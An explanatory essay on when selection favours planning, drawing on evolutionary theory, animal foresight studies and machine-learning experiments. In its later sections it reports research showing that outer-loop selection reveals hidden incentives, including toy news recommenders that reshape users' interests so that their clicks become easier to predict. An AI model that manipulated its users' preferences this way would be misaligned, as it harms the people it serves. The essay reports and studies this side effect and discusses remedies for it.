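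In the office-supplies market, the equivalent would be to replace "order from supplier A" with "favour whichever supplier has earned the most per order so far, and occasionally try another". The new rule works in markets its programmer has never seen. Robson also shows that, conversely, any rule that does as well as possible for every set of payoffs must behave as if it were maximizing this utility function. But an individual can behave that way without calculating utility. The philosopher Jack Vromen is sceptical of the evolutionary story, and argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary work.

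Selection may also instill goals that are narrower than success itself. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake, when only offspring count in evolution. They answer that evolutionary history has established that food is good for reproduction, but only the individual knows where the food is today. It therefore makes sense for selection to build in the desire for food while the individual works out how to find it. If AI systems came to value money for its own sake, they would seek resources without the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described, though they might still plan how to get money.

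A setting favours planning specifically only if learners and fixed rules both do badly in it. Learners do badly when the first mistake is fatal. A service that goes bankrupt because customers pay late can't use what it has learned, while a planner might foresee the problem and hold back some cash. Learning is also hard when results come late. If a cheap supplier fails six months after a service starts using it, the service has made hundreds of other decisions in between, and a learner that adjusts to recent results will keep ordering from that supplier until it is too late. A planner that reads the supplier's accounts could avoid the loss, though so could a fixed rule about accounts if somebody had written one. New situations are the hardest for both learners and fixed rules, because there is no experience to learn from and nobody has written a rule yet.

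Tight deadlines favour fixed responses over planning, and high-speed trading is an extreme case. If 15 per cent of the planner's answers arrive too late to count, its success rate falls from 95 to 81 per cent. Subtracting c = 0.10 for planning leaves a score of 0.71, which is lower than that of a fixed response that is right three times in four. Expensive computing also favours fixed responses, and cheaper computing can reverse the result. If c is 0.02 instead of 0.10, the same planner scores 0.93 when it is on time and beats even the fixed response that is right 90 per cent of the time.

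### Paying off before the variant disappears

Selection can't favour planning just because it will be useful later. Each version of a system has to do well enough to survive along the way, which is a problem if planning has several parts that are useless on their own. For example, a forecasting module earns nothing for a service that can't act on forecasts, but it still costs money to run.

The *Baldwin effect*, named after James Mark Baldwin's 1896 suggestion, is one way around such obstacles. What an animal learns doesn't enter its genes, but its ability to learn can affect which genes spread. Houghton (2024) explains that learning gives value to an otherwise useless partial set of the required genes. Suppose a service needs ten on-off settings and earns money only if all ten are right. A version with nine right settings does no better than a version with none, so selection can't favour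 it. Now suppose each version leaves some settings open and tries random values for them. A version with five settings fixed correctly and five open finds the full combination after 32 tries on average, and one with seven fixed correctly and three open finds it after eight. The second version starts earning sooner, so selection can favour it.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a process of this kind and found that organisms that could learn evolved much faster than those that couldn't. Some genes had fixed values and others were open to trial and error. Open genes became more common at first, but correct fixed genes later replaced many of them because searching reduced fitness. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation mainly showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn, rather than that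 learnt behaviour becomes innate. The organisms learned by random search, as *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out, so they did not plan.

The later phase of the simulation suggests how planners could lose a market they helped to create. For example, a purchasing agent might work out a good way to handle late payments, and its company could then write the method into a cheap script and stop paying for the agent. An engineer can make such a change in an afternoon, much faster than genetic evolution, which needs many generations.

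Turner and colleagues describe another obstacle, which is that new abilities usually start out poor. In their model, animals whose first sensors fall short of the condition for invasion disappear before selection can improve the sensors. A population's history also matters. In one example, predators become deadlier, so that failing to detect one does twice as much harm as before. Populations that already detect predators well evolve even better detection, while those that detect them badly lose the ability and go back to constant defence. A single change in a market could therefore lead to better planners or to none, depending on how good the existing ones were.

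Even a good planner may not last long enough to benefit. Suppose an agent in the office-supplies market can spend 30 dollars now on vetting suppliers and save 100 dollars a year later. With the small cash reserve, it has a 10 per cent monthly risk of closing and so a 28 per cent chance of lasting the year. The expected saving is 28 dollars, which is less than the agent would spend. With the large reserve, the monthly risk is 1 per cent, the chance of lasting the year is 89 per cent, and the expected saving is 89 dollars. Foresight is therefore worth more to systems that already hold resources, and selection for large reserves could make later selection for planning more likely.

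The company's review schedule can have the same effect as bankruptcy. If managers drop the lowest earners every three months, the agent that paid for vetting trails its rivals by 30 dollars at the first three reviews and may be dropped before the saving arrives. Unlike natural selection, managers can also keep a planner that is losing money because they expect it to improve. Its survival then depends on their foresight and on how long they are willing to cover its losses.

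## How foresight evolved in animals, and where it was lost

Animals have competed with one another for more than half a billion years, yet only a few groups show good signs of planning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a ladder of four kinds of creature that helps to sort the evidence. Each kind keeps the methods of those below it and adds one of its own. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) compares the ladder with rival schemes.

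| Creature | What it adds | Equivalent in the office-supplies market |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inherited behaviour, which only natural selection improves | A service with a fixed cash reserve |
| Skinnerian | Conditioning: it repeats what has paid off | A service that tries two suppliers and keeps the better one |
| Popperian | An internal model on which it can test actions | An agent that forecasts a late payment and saves for it |
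| Gregorian | Language and models of other minds | An agent that also reads what other buyers have written about suppliers |

Planning begins with the Popperian creatures. Most of the theory about when flexibility pays concerns the step below, from inherited behaviour to conditioning.

The ladder ranks abilities but doesn't explain how a lineage moves from one to the next. According to Barron and colleagues, selection for efficiency or robustness rearranges the nervous system, and the new arrangement incidentally makes other abilities possible later. Insect brains, for example, feed the output of later stages back into earlier ones. These loops keep a signal active for a while, which gives the insect a kind of working memory, and they support elementary predictions about the results of its own actions. The Popperian step may therefore have been gradual, and its beginnings may have had little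 to do with planning.

### From seeing farther to looking ahead

The neuroscientist Malcolm MacIver has proposed a reason why some vertebrates took that step. His argument starts with the fact that light travels poorly through water. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so it needs a fast escape response more than time to think. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) estimate that an animal in water has about a second to decide.

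MacIver, the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz and others report in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017) that the eyes of certain fish tripled in size and moved to the top of the head, starting about 385 million years ago and long before their fins became limbs. The average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres over some 12 million years. Bigger eyes use more energy and would hardly have extended these animals' view under water. One group that later returned to the water full time went back to fish-sized eyes, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017). MacIver and Schmitz infer that the animals were looking through air, probably hunting at the surface as crocodiles do, and that the sight of prey on the shore then helped to select for limbs.

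Vertebrates could see about a hundred times as far on land as in water, so they had at least a hundred times as long to decide what to do. Mugan and MacIver think that extra time was necessary for planning but perhaps not sufficient. Plants and uneven ground also meant that a chase could unfold in many ways. An animal that spots a predator beyond a line of bushes can run, hide or circle around it, and the best choice depends on what the predator does next.

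The fossils support the claims about eyes, but they don't record planning. MacIver himself told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017), that information "doesn't fossilize well". *From water to land*, a review of how eyes evolved, suggests only that seeing farther may have driven the growth of more complex brains.

### Prey that imagine the chase

Mugan and MacIver used a simulation to test whether long-range vision and obstacles would make planning useful. A prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid tried to reach a safe corner, at least 14 moves away, before a predator caught it. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey, and it chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise. In the open-water version, the grid had no obstacles and the prey could see one to five cells ahead. In the land version, the prey could see any distance,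 but obstacles blocked both animals' view.

Some prey planned each move by simulating their own possible moves and the predator's likely replies, then choosing a move that tended to end well. The number of future states they could simulate ranged from 1 to 5,000. Even 5,000 states let them look only about six moves ahead, because four directions at each step produce 4,096 sequences of six moves. Looking fourteen moves ahead would involve about 268 million sequences.

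Other prey acted from habit, which Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-Like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) compares to typing a memorized password. Each had a set of complete routes that had worked for the best planners. It picked one, favoring routes that had kept it alive before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

| Setting | Share of cells blocked | Successful routes | Survival of planners against habit |
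|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | None | Few, mostly along the edges | No significant difference |
| Sparse land | Up to about 5% | Few | No significant difference |
| Patchy land | About 8–15% | Many | Planners survived more often |
| Dense land | About 19–32% | Few | No significant difference |

(The study measures clutter by a formula for entropy, and the percentages here convert its three bands.)

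In open water, prey survived more often the farther they saw and the more states they simulated. But habitual prey did just as well with routes copied from those planners, so once a planner had found good routes, a simpler animal could reuse them. On patchy land, the best route depended on where the predator went, so no stored route could account for it. Planners there hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way. They also needed to see far. In the settings with the greatest variety of routes, planners that could see only one, three or five cells ahead did no better than habitual prey with a long view.

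The habitual prey are a weak baseline because they don't react to the predator, while a real fish at least turns away from one that approaches. Some of the planners' lead on patchy land could therefore come from reacting to the predator, which a simple rule can do. But Mugan and MacIver also compared planners with each other, and simulating more states raised survival most at the same intermediate level of clutter. That is better evidence that looking ahead was itself useful.

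The simulation also made planning unrealistically easy. The clock stopped while the prey planned, planning used no energy, and the prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator. The simulation therefore estimates the benefits of planning, but not whether they outweigh the time, energy and information it requires. None of the prey bred, so the study indicates where selection might favour planning but does not show that selection would produce it.

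Mugan and MacIver also gave some prey a mixed strategy that required less planning. These prey relied on habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only in well-connected parts, where more routes were open. They survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. The equivalent for a company would be to handle routine orders with a script and call an expensive planner only when an order could be handled in several ways.

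Animals fit the hypothesis imperfectly. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence of planning in them than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles may lack the computing power, since planning takes exponentially more work with each further step, while a habit takes the same effort however long it is. Among invertebrates, they find the best evidence of planning in jumping spiders and in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both have unusually sharp eyes, but cephalopods live in water. Mugan and MacIver also think that planning probably began in slower situations than a chase, such as an early mammal using smell to find its way around a den it had learned to avoid.

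### What brains and learning cost

Breeding experiments can measure some of the trade-offs that the simulation left out. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred lines of guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in neuron number. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, grew more slowly in their first ten weeks and tended to have fewer offspring.

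Large brains brought benefits too. Large-brained females did better on a numerical learning task. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) put males in a maze with a female at the end, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. Females from the large-brained lines also survived better among predators, according to the summary of breeding experiments in *The quick are the dead*. The benefits of a larger brain could therefore outweigh its drawbacks in a dangerous stream but not in a safe one.

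The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the inference that the guppies' larger brains made them better learners, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later experiment, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, tested 96 females on a task in which the rewarded choice repeatedly changed, and found no link between brain size and the strategy a fish used. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, for *Scientists Breed Smarter Fish But Reveal the Costs of Big Brains*, that she was wary of extending the breeding experiment's result to other species, in which large brains may have different drawbacks.

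Fruit flies allow a more direct test, because researchers can select for learning itself. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Mery and Kawecki bred from flies that learned which of two materials to lay their eggs on. Within about 20 generations, the descendants learned markedly better, and at least one set of populations also did better on a different task with different stimuli. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of the better learners competed less well, a disadvantage that a fly can have even if it never uses what it learns.

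The trade-off also appears in the other direction. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that young flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 per cent less well than normal, although the difference disappeared with age. Populations that adapted to poor food also lost learning ability (*Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, 2008). Learning declined in these flies as a correlated effect of selection for other traits, not because anyone selected against it.

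Learning is less of a burden for some species. *What are the costs of learning?* reports no loss of lifespan, fat reserves or fertility in parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning. But when the researchers stopped selecting for it, the wasps' learning ability gradually fell back to its original level, and it fell faster than in lines where they had only relaxed the selection. They took this as a sign that fast learning has a small disadvantage their other measurements had missed.

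Breeders chose the direction of selection in these experiments, so a trait could spread even if it did the animal more harm than good. *The quick are the dead* followed pheasants in the wild and found that birds that were slower to reverse a learned association survived longer. This correlation doesn't show that slow reversal kept them alive, but it is a reason not to assume that quicker adjustment always helps.

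All of these studies concern brain size or simple learning. They show that selection can make an animal learn better, and that how much the animal gives up in return varies a great deal between species. None of them selected for planning, and how much an animal gives up for the Popperian step remains unmeasured.

### Costly organs that disappeared

When an animal no longer needs an ability that uses a lot of energy, selection can also remove it. Mexican cavefish are the standard example. Their ancestors were sighted river fish, but several populations that settled in dark caves have lost their eyes and some of the brain tissue that processes vision. Eyes and visual tissue use energy even in the dark, so a cavefish without them can live on less food. Saving energy may not be the whole explanation, because some of the genes that enlarge a cavefish's taste organs also shrink its eyes. Blindness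 may therefore be partly a side effect of selection for larger taste organs.

Cavefish lost their sight rather than their foresight, and they still navigate and learn. Their case is relevant to planning because planning depends on information about distant things. In Mugan and MacIver's patchy environments, prey with short-range vision lost the advantage of planning, even though they could simulate as many states as before. A lineage that loses long-range vision gains less from maintaining the brain tissue that used it.

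Most living matter never had such a brain. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that plants hold most of the carbon in living things, bacteria come second, and all animals together hold a tiny share. Plants and bacteria have been under selection for as long as animals have, and they have done very well with growth responses, chemical sensing and rapid reproduction. Competition has no general tendency to replace simple organisms with planners.

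### Ravens, apes and a model without foresight

It is hard to say exactly how many species plan, because conditioning can produce behaviour that looks like planning. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) describes in detail two well-known experiments that illustrate this problem and tries to reproduce their results without assuming foresight.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects before it left the room. The ape returned an hour later, or 14 hours later in one test, and could get the food only if it had taken the tool. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) ran a similar test with ravens, in which the useful object was either a stone that worked an apparatus or a bottle cap that the bird could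 trade with a person for food. In some trials, they also offered a small piece of food immediately. Apes and ravens chose the useful object more often than chance would predict, and the ravens usually chose it over the small piece of food. Both teams concluded that the animals had planned.

Lind's simulated animals remember two kinds of value. One, v, is the learned value of doing a particular thing in response to a particular stimulus. The other, w, is the learned value of the stimulus itself. After each experience, both move towards the value of whatever came next:

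Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, such as food, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind sets at 0.2. Through these updates, earlier steps gain value from the steps that follow them. Suppose a raven takes a bottle cap, meets a person, hands over the cap and gets food with a value of 6. After the first trial, the sight of the person has a learned value of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. From the second trial, taking the cap also gains value because it leads to the sight of the person.

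If taking the cap starts with a value of 1, its value rises to about 2.3 after six such trials, more than the small reward's value of 2. Kabadayi and Osvath gave their ravens 35 training trials with the cap, and by then the value would be 5.98 (ignoring a small amount that the model subtracts for each action). Under Lind's choice rule, a bird with only these two options would then take the cap 98 per cent of the time. It would look patient and far-sighted without ever having pictured the later exchange.

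Lind ran each full procedure on 500 simulated animals. They picked the useful objects more often than chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes. Their results also followed most of the rises and dips in the real animals' results from one test to the next. When Lind removed w, so that the simulated animals could learn only from the immediate result of an action, they failed completely, preferring the small reward and never learning to take the tool.

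Simulated ravens, however, did worse than real ones with the stone, and the model was least accurate for Mulcahy and Call's last test, where apes got food for bringing the tool back without using it. The apes brought the right tool only 2 times in 16, fewer than the model predicted. Mulcahy and Call had designed that test to rule out conditioning. Lind replies that the connection between tool and food was less clear than in the other tests, which would also slow conditioning. He adds that experiments on jays, which store food for later, are beyond his model.

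Lind concludes that nobody can rule out associative learning as a full explanation of these two studies, though he doesn't claim to have proved that ravens and apes can't plan. *Great apes can defer exchange* raises a similar doubt about its own results, because after so much training the apes might have picked up the token simply because of its past rewards.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal can't currently sense, in a domain for which evolution hasn't specially prepared it. Lind's model meets that definition even though it can't simulate outcomes. A stricter definition requires a planner to choose by predicting consequences. A better test for that is to change the consequences and see whether the animal's choice changes before the animal has tried the old choice again. For example,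 an experimenter could make the ravens' food taste bad and then offer them the bottle cap again. A planner should lose interest in the cap at once, while a conditioned bird would keep taking it until a few exchanges had gone badly. The purchasing agent passed a similar test when banks began to offer cheap credit, and the services with fixed reserves failed it.

Mugan and MacIver cite an experiment that recorded a rat's brain activity as it paused at a fork in a maze. Its place-coding neurons fired as if it were already moving along the path ahead. Some neuroscientists interpret this as the rat imagining its options. The recordings are more direct evidence about the mechanism than a correct choice of tool, but they don't settle how far ahead rats can plan.

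### Programs that evolved to learn

With digital organisms, researchers can keep a complete record of how an ability evolved, which fossils can't provide. In the research platform Avida, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. In *Early Evolution of Memory Usage in Digital Organisms*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2010) let such programs evolve on trails with signposts, some of which meant only "turn the same way as last time". Some programs evolved to store their last turn and use it, although nobody had written a memory routine for them.

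In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2020), Pontes, Mobley and colleagues started with programs that neither moved nor learned, and put them on trails where the meaning of a cue could differ from one lifetime to the next. Simple reflexes evolved first, and learning later built on them. Learning evolved only when some features of the trails stayed the same across generations, so that reflexes could evolve, while others changed between generations but held steady within one life. David Stephens had identified the second condition in theory. The programs also evolved an internal signal of success or failure that guided their learning, much like the inherited scores for outcomes that Robson derived.

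These experiments confirm that selection can produce Skinnerian creatures from Darwinian ones without a designer writing the learning rule. They don't show that it can produce Popperian ones. A program can follow a trail by responding to each signpost in turn, so predicting several steps ahead would have gained it little.

### What engineers can skip

AI developers can build planning into a system without waiting for it to evolve. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey could plan because the researchers gave them Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use. Engineers can also move a planning module from one product to another, for example from a chess program to a purchasing service. Animals can't copy a brain structure from a distant lineage, so foresight had to evolve separately in each lineage that has it. The small number of animal lineages that plan is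 therefore weak evidence that only a few kinds of AI product will.

Language models have another shortcut, because people have written down many plans, from recipes to military histories, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns what good plans look like. On Dennett's ladder, it takes material from the Gregorian level without having gone through the levels below. It may reproduce the form of a plan without predicting consequences itself, so its written plans alone don't show that it is a Popperian creature. But its developer can get a system that proposes plans even if no market ever rewarded planning.

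An animal has to feed its brain tissue every day, and the flies' learning ability burdened them as larvae, before they had learned anything. A company, by contrast, can rent a planner for one difficult order and pay nothing for it the next day. Occasional planning is therefore much less of a burden for AI than for animals, and AI faces less of the pressure that led cavefish to lose their eyes. A company that stops using its planner can also keep the code on a disk, while a living population has no such backup of an unused ability.

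Where AI systems do compete on results, the animal evidence suggests that planning would spread where good information is available and the best move depends on what others do. Stored routines were enough for simulated prey in open water and in crowded settings, but planning helped on patchy land, where both conditions held. By this comparison, planning would probably be more useful in a negotiation with several suppliers, which is more like the patchy land, than in a market of standard orders at known prices, which is more like the open water.

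Planners can also have far more influence than their share of the population. Humans are a tiny part of living biomass, but by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's estimate, humans and their livestock together far outweigh all wild mammals. Most of the living world did not become better at planning while this happened. Similarly, if simple AI services outnumbered planners a thousand to one, we could infer little from that ratio about which of them controlled the money.

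## Selection over learners built to be short-sighted

A simple system can act as if it looked ahead when it is selected from many such systems for its delayed results. Suppose that in the office-supplies market, paying a supplier promptly costs a purchasing service 1 dollar in interest, and the supplier then takes 2 dollars off the next order. Each service trains only on the cost of its present order, which is always a dollar lower if it pays late. But over a month of 100 orders, a service that always pays promptly spends 98 dollars less than one that always pays late. If the company copies whichever services spent least over the month, prompt payment can spread even though training pushes every service away from it.

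Machine-learning researchers call each learner's own training the *inner loop* and the process that compares whole learners the *outer loop*. The *interval* is the number of inner steps between comparisons. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of one branch of reinforcement learning (training by reward), explains that engineers like such arrangements because learners can acquire whatever properties the environment requires without anybody designing those properties by hand. Learners can also acquire properties that the designers meant to keep out.

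*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration of this kind of selection. It concerns algorithms that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. Training only on the present click doesn't reward the recommender for changing its users, so that incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that selects among recommenders can reveal the incentive, even if the measure of success stays the same.

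### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of their experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed at DeepMind. Its usual purpose is to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how a network trains, such as the size of each change to its parameters. In the version that Krueger and colleagues describe, the program repeats four steps:

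1. It trains many learners side by side for one interval, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. It scores every learner.
3. It replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, parameters and hyperparameters included.
4. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random and resumes training.

Because the program copies parameters as well as settings, selection acts directly on the learners' learned behavior. The score used for selection also need not be the quantity that the inner loop improves. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation systems on a standard measure of translation quality, which can differ from what the training steps optimize.

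The outer loop also has a limited horizon, because a learner must do well by the next comparison. Engineers who set the learning rate by hand often keep it high for much of a run before lowering it. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), population-based training is too greedy to match a good schedule like this and can produce worse networks.

### Two tests of short-sightedness

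Krueger and colleagues devised two very small tests in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now. In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the total squared error. On any single step, it does best by predicting zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero for both has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an average loss of about 1.25, because its slightly worse guesses about the second number remove all its error on the first.

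The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The inner loop trains the agent only on the present reward, so the agent should learn to defect. An agent that cooperates fails this test, because its designers wanted it to ignore the future.

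Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Populations under selection often failed, even though the inner loop was just as short-sighted and the outer loop scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that populations failed only when they were large enough and the intervals were short enough. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for the outer loop to copy, and short intervals let it copy them more often. In terms of the Price equation, copying raised cooperation while training lowered it, and short intervals left training less time to undo the effect of copying.

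### Why copying favoured cooperation

One possible cause is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop. If an interval lasts several steps, a learner that cooperated on the second-to-last step starts the last one in a better position. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. They used it to increase the total reward over the whole interval. Learners became cooperative only when the interval was longer than one step, which is consistent with this explanation.

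However, population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed another cause, a correlation between a learner's current action and its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until agent 1 switches to defection. After each step, the program replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best, with no inner training. They follow the example for two steps. The later steps below use the same rules, with ties broken arbitrarily.

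| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What the program copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over agent 1 |
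| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over agent 2 |

A learner that defects scores well only on the step after it cooperated. Once its previous move was also a defection, it scores lower than the cooperators, and copies of them replace it.

A further control experiment tested correlation without an outer loop. It used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected last time, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and it would learn to defect. But its past choices determine which situations it meets. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. Given the reward table, those averages imply that only 43 per cent of its defections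 followed a cooperation, compared with 93 per cent of its cooperations. The averages were similar because the agent mostly cooperated in the better state, which is the one that follows a cooperation.

This result depends on a special starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a false memory of one unrewarding defection and started it in the cooperative state. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. So even without selection, correlation can make short-sighted training fail, but the Q-learning experiment gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

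None of these learners planned. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent under selection receives no observations, and its whole policy is a single number, its probability of defecting, so it cannot model the next step. If the experimenters changed the rewards so that cooperation no longer led to higher rewards later, the agent would keep cooperating until training or copying changed that number. On Dennett's ladder, the cooperation that selection maintains is Darwinian, like the fixed cash reserve. A larger network under the same pressure might come to plan, but showing that it did would require evidence from inside the network.

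Selection over longer periods matters most where present and later rewards conflict. In the market model of *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), the settings that short-sighted incentives favour also maximize long-run growth in wealth, so an outer loop that judged those traders by their long-run results would have little to change. By contrast, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) models a population that learns which simple rule to follow in a repeated game. Each rule consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the opponent cooperates and one for after it defects. Rules are scored by their average long-run payoff, so a rule that depends only on the opponent's last move can spread because of effects many moves later.

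### News readers who became easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network chose the top article, and the user clicked on an article. Users became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and their interest in its topic always increased. The network was trained to predict clicks. In half the runs, an outer loop compared 20 such networks after every ten steps and copied the more accurate ones.

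With the outer loop, the networks became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, most sites had only one type of user left. A more accurate recommender might change its users more even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks of equal accuracy. In that comparison, selection was associated with more change in users above 60 per cent accuracy and less change below it. They infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that selection reveals.

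The 60 per cent threshold is specific to this simulation and can't be applied to real recommenders. Krueger and colleagues call the simulated site an extremely crude representation of reality, and they built in the ways its users change. They found similar results under other settings only if the site began with a roughly even mix of users and lost or gained users faster than it changed their interests. The experiment adds to the smaller tests by showing that an outer loop that selects on accuracy alone can increase a side effect that nobody asked for.

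The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. Several learners work in separate copies of the environment and change places after every step, so a learner that makes a sacrifice for the future leaves the benefit to its successor. In the office-supplies market, the service that paid promptly would move to another customer account, and a rival would collect the 2-dollar discount. The prompt payer would lose its reward and the rival's score would improve, making the outer loop less likely to copy the prompt payer.

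Context swapping brought both small tests close to the results of ordinary training, although populations of ten that were compared after every step still cooperated as much as 20 per cent of the time. It also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling into cooperation. On the news site, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under selection, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site become different from one another, so a recommendation that is good in one may be bad in another. Real groups of users would differ at least as much as these copies do.

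*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers limit how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and in total over a longer period. An outer loop could still favour systems that change their users, but only up to those limits. The shifts are hard to measure because preferences are not directly visible. The proposal therefore relies on comparing a person's choices in a fixed situation before and after, and someone still has to separate the system's influence from ordinary changes of mind.

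### From clicks to hours of viewing

Commercial recommenders have changed in a way that resembles these experiments. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube shifted its main aim from clicks to watch time and longer sessions. *Agentic AI* (2026) finds two compatible explanations: YouTube was trying to make its advertising business work at scale, and engineers across the industry were coming to rely on behaviour, such as viewing time, as evidence of what people like.

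YouTube later applied reinforcement learning to the same problem. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system whose stated aim is each user's long-term satisfaction. The system summarizes a user's history, assigns a probability to each of millions of videos, and makes a choice more likely if a large reward followed it. A recommendation that the user ignores gets no reward at that step, but the total reward for a choice includes what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours. The system can therefore learn to recommend a video that leads to more viewing later. It doesn't need to predict that viewing, because the logs already record what followed similar choices.

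Those logs come from earlier recommenders, so a new version can inherit their biases. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with an old recommender that showed the worst items most often. A new learner trained on the logs without correction showed the middle items about three times as often as the best one. They corrected this by giving more weight to choices that the old recommender had rarely made.

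YouTube tested successive versions on live traffic, mainly measuring time spent watching. Adding some randomly varied recommendations to the training data raised viewing time by 0.07 per cent. The correction for old habits didn't significantly change viewing time, although users watched 0.53 per cent more videos. A further correction, to account for the system showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each version was the baseline for the next, so the gains can't simply be added up.

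This was an outer loop, but it doesn't show that selection produced the longer horizon, because the new and old versions trained on the same reward in every experiment. YouTube's engineers had already decided to count several hours of behaviour, and they used the tests to choose among ways of learning from it. Evidence for selection would be a trial in which versions with short and long rewards competed and the long one won because of its results. Chen and colleagues report no such trial. The system was also only one of many that proposed videos, and a separate program ranked the proposals before users saw them.

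Competition may still have influenced the engineers, since longer viewing helped YouTube sell advertising. But that influence would have gone through people who understood the goal and chose a method suited to it, unlike Alchian's travellers, who needed no such understanding.

In recent work, engineers still lengthen learners' horizons deliberately. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the YouTube method to the reward from a whole session, though its system still learns only from past logs. Engineers also lengthen the outer loop's horizon. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) allows the outer loop's choices to be evaluated after one inner update or after several, and calls only the one-update version myopic.

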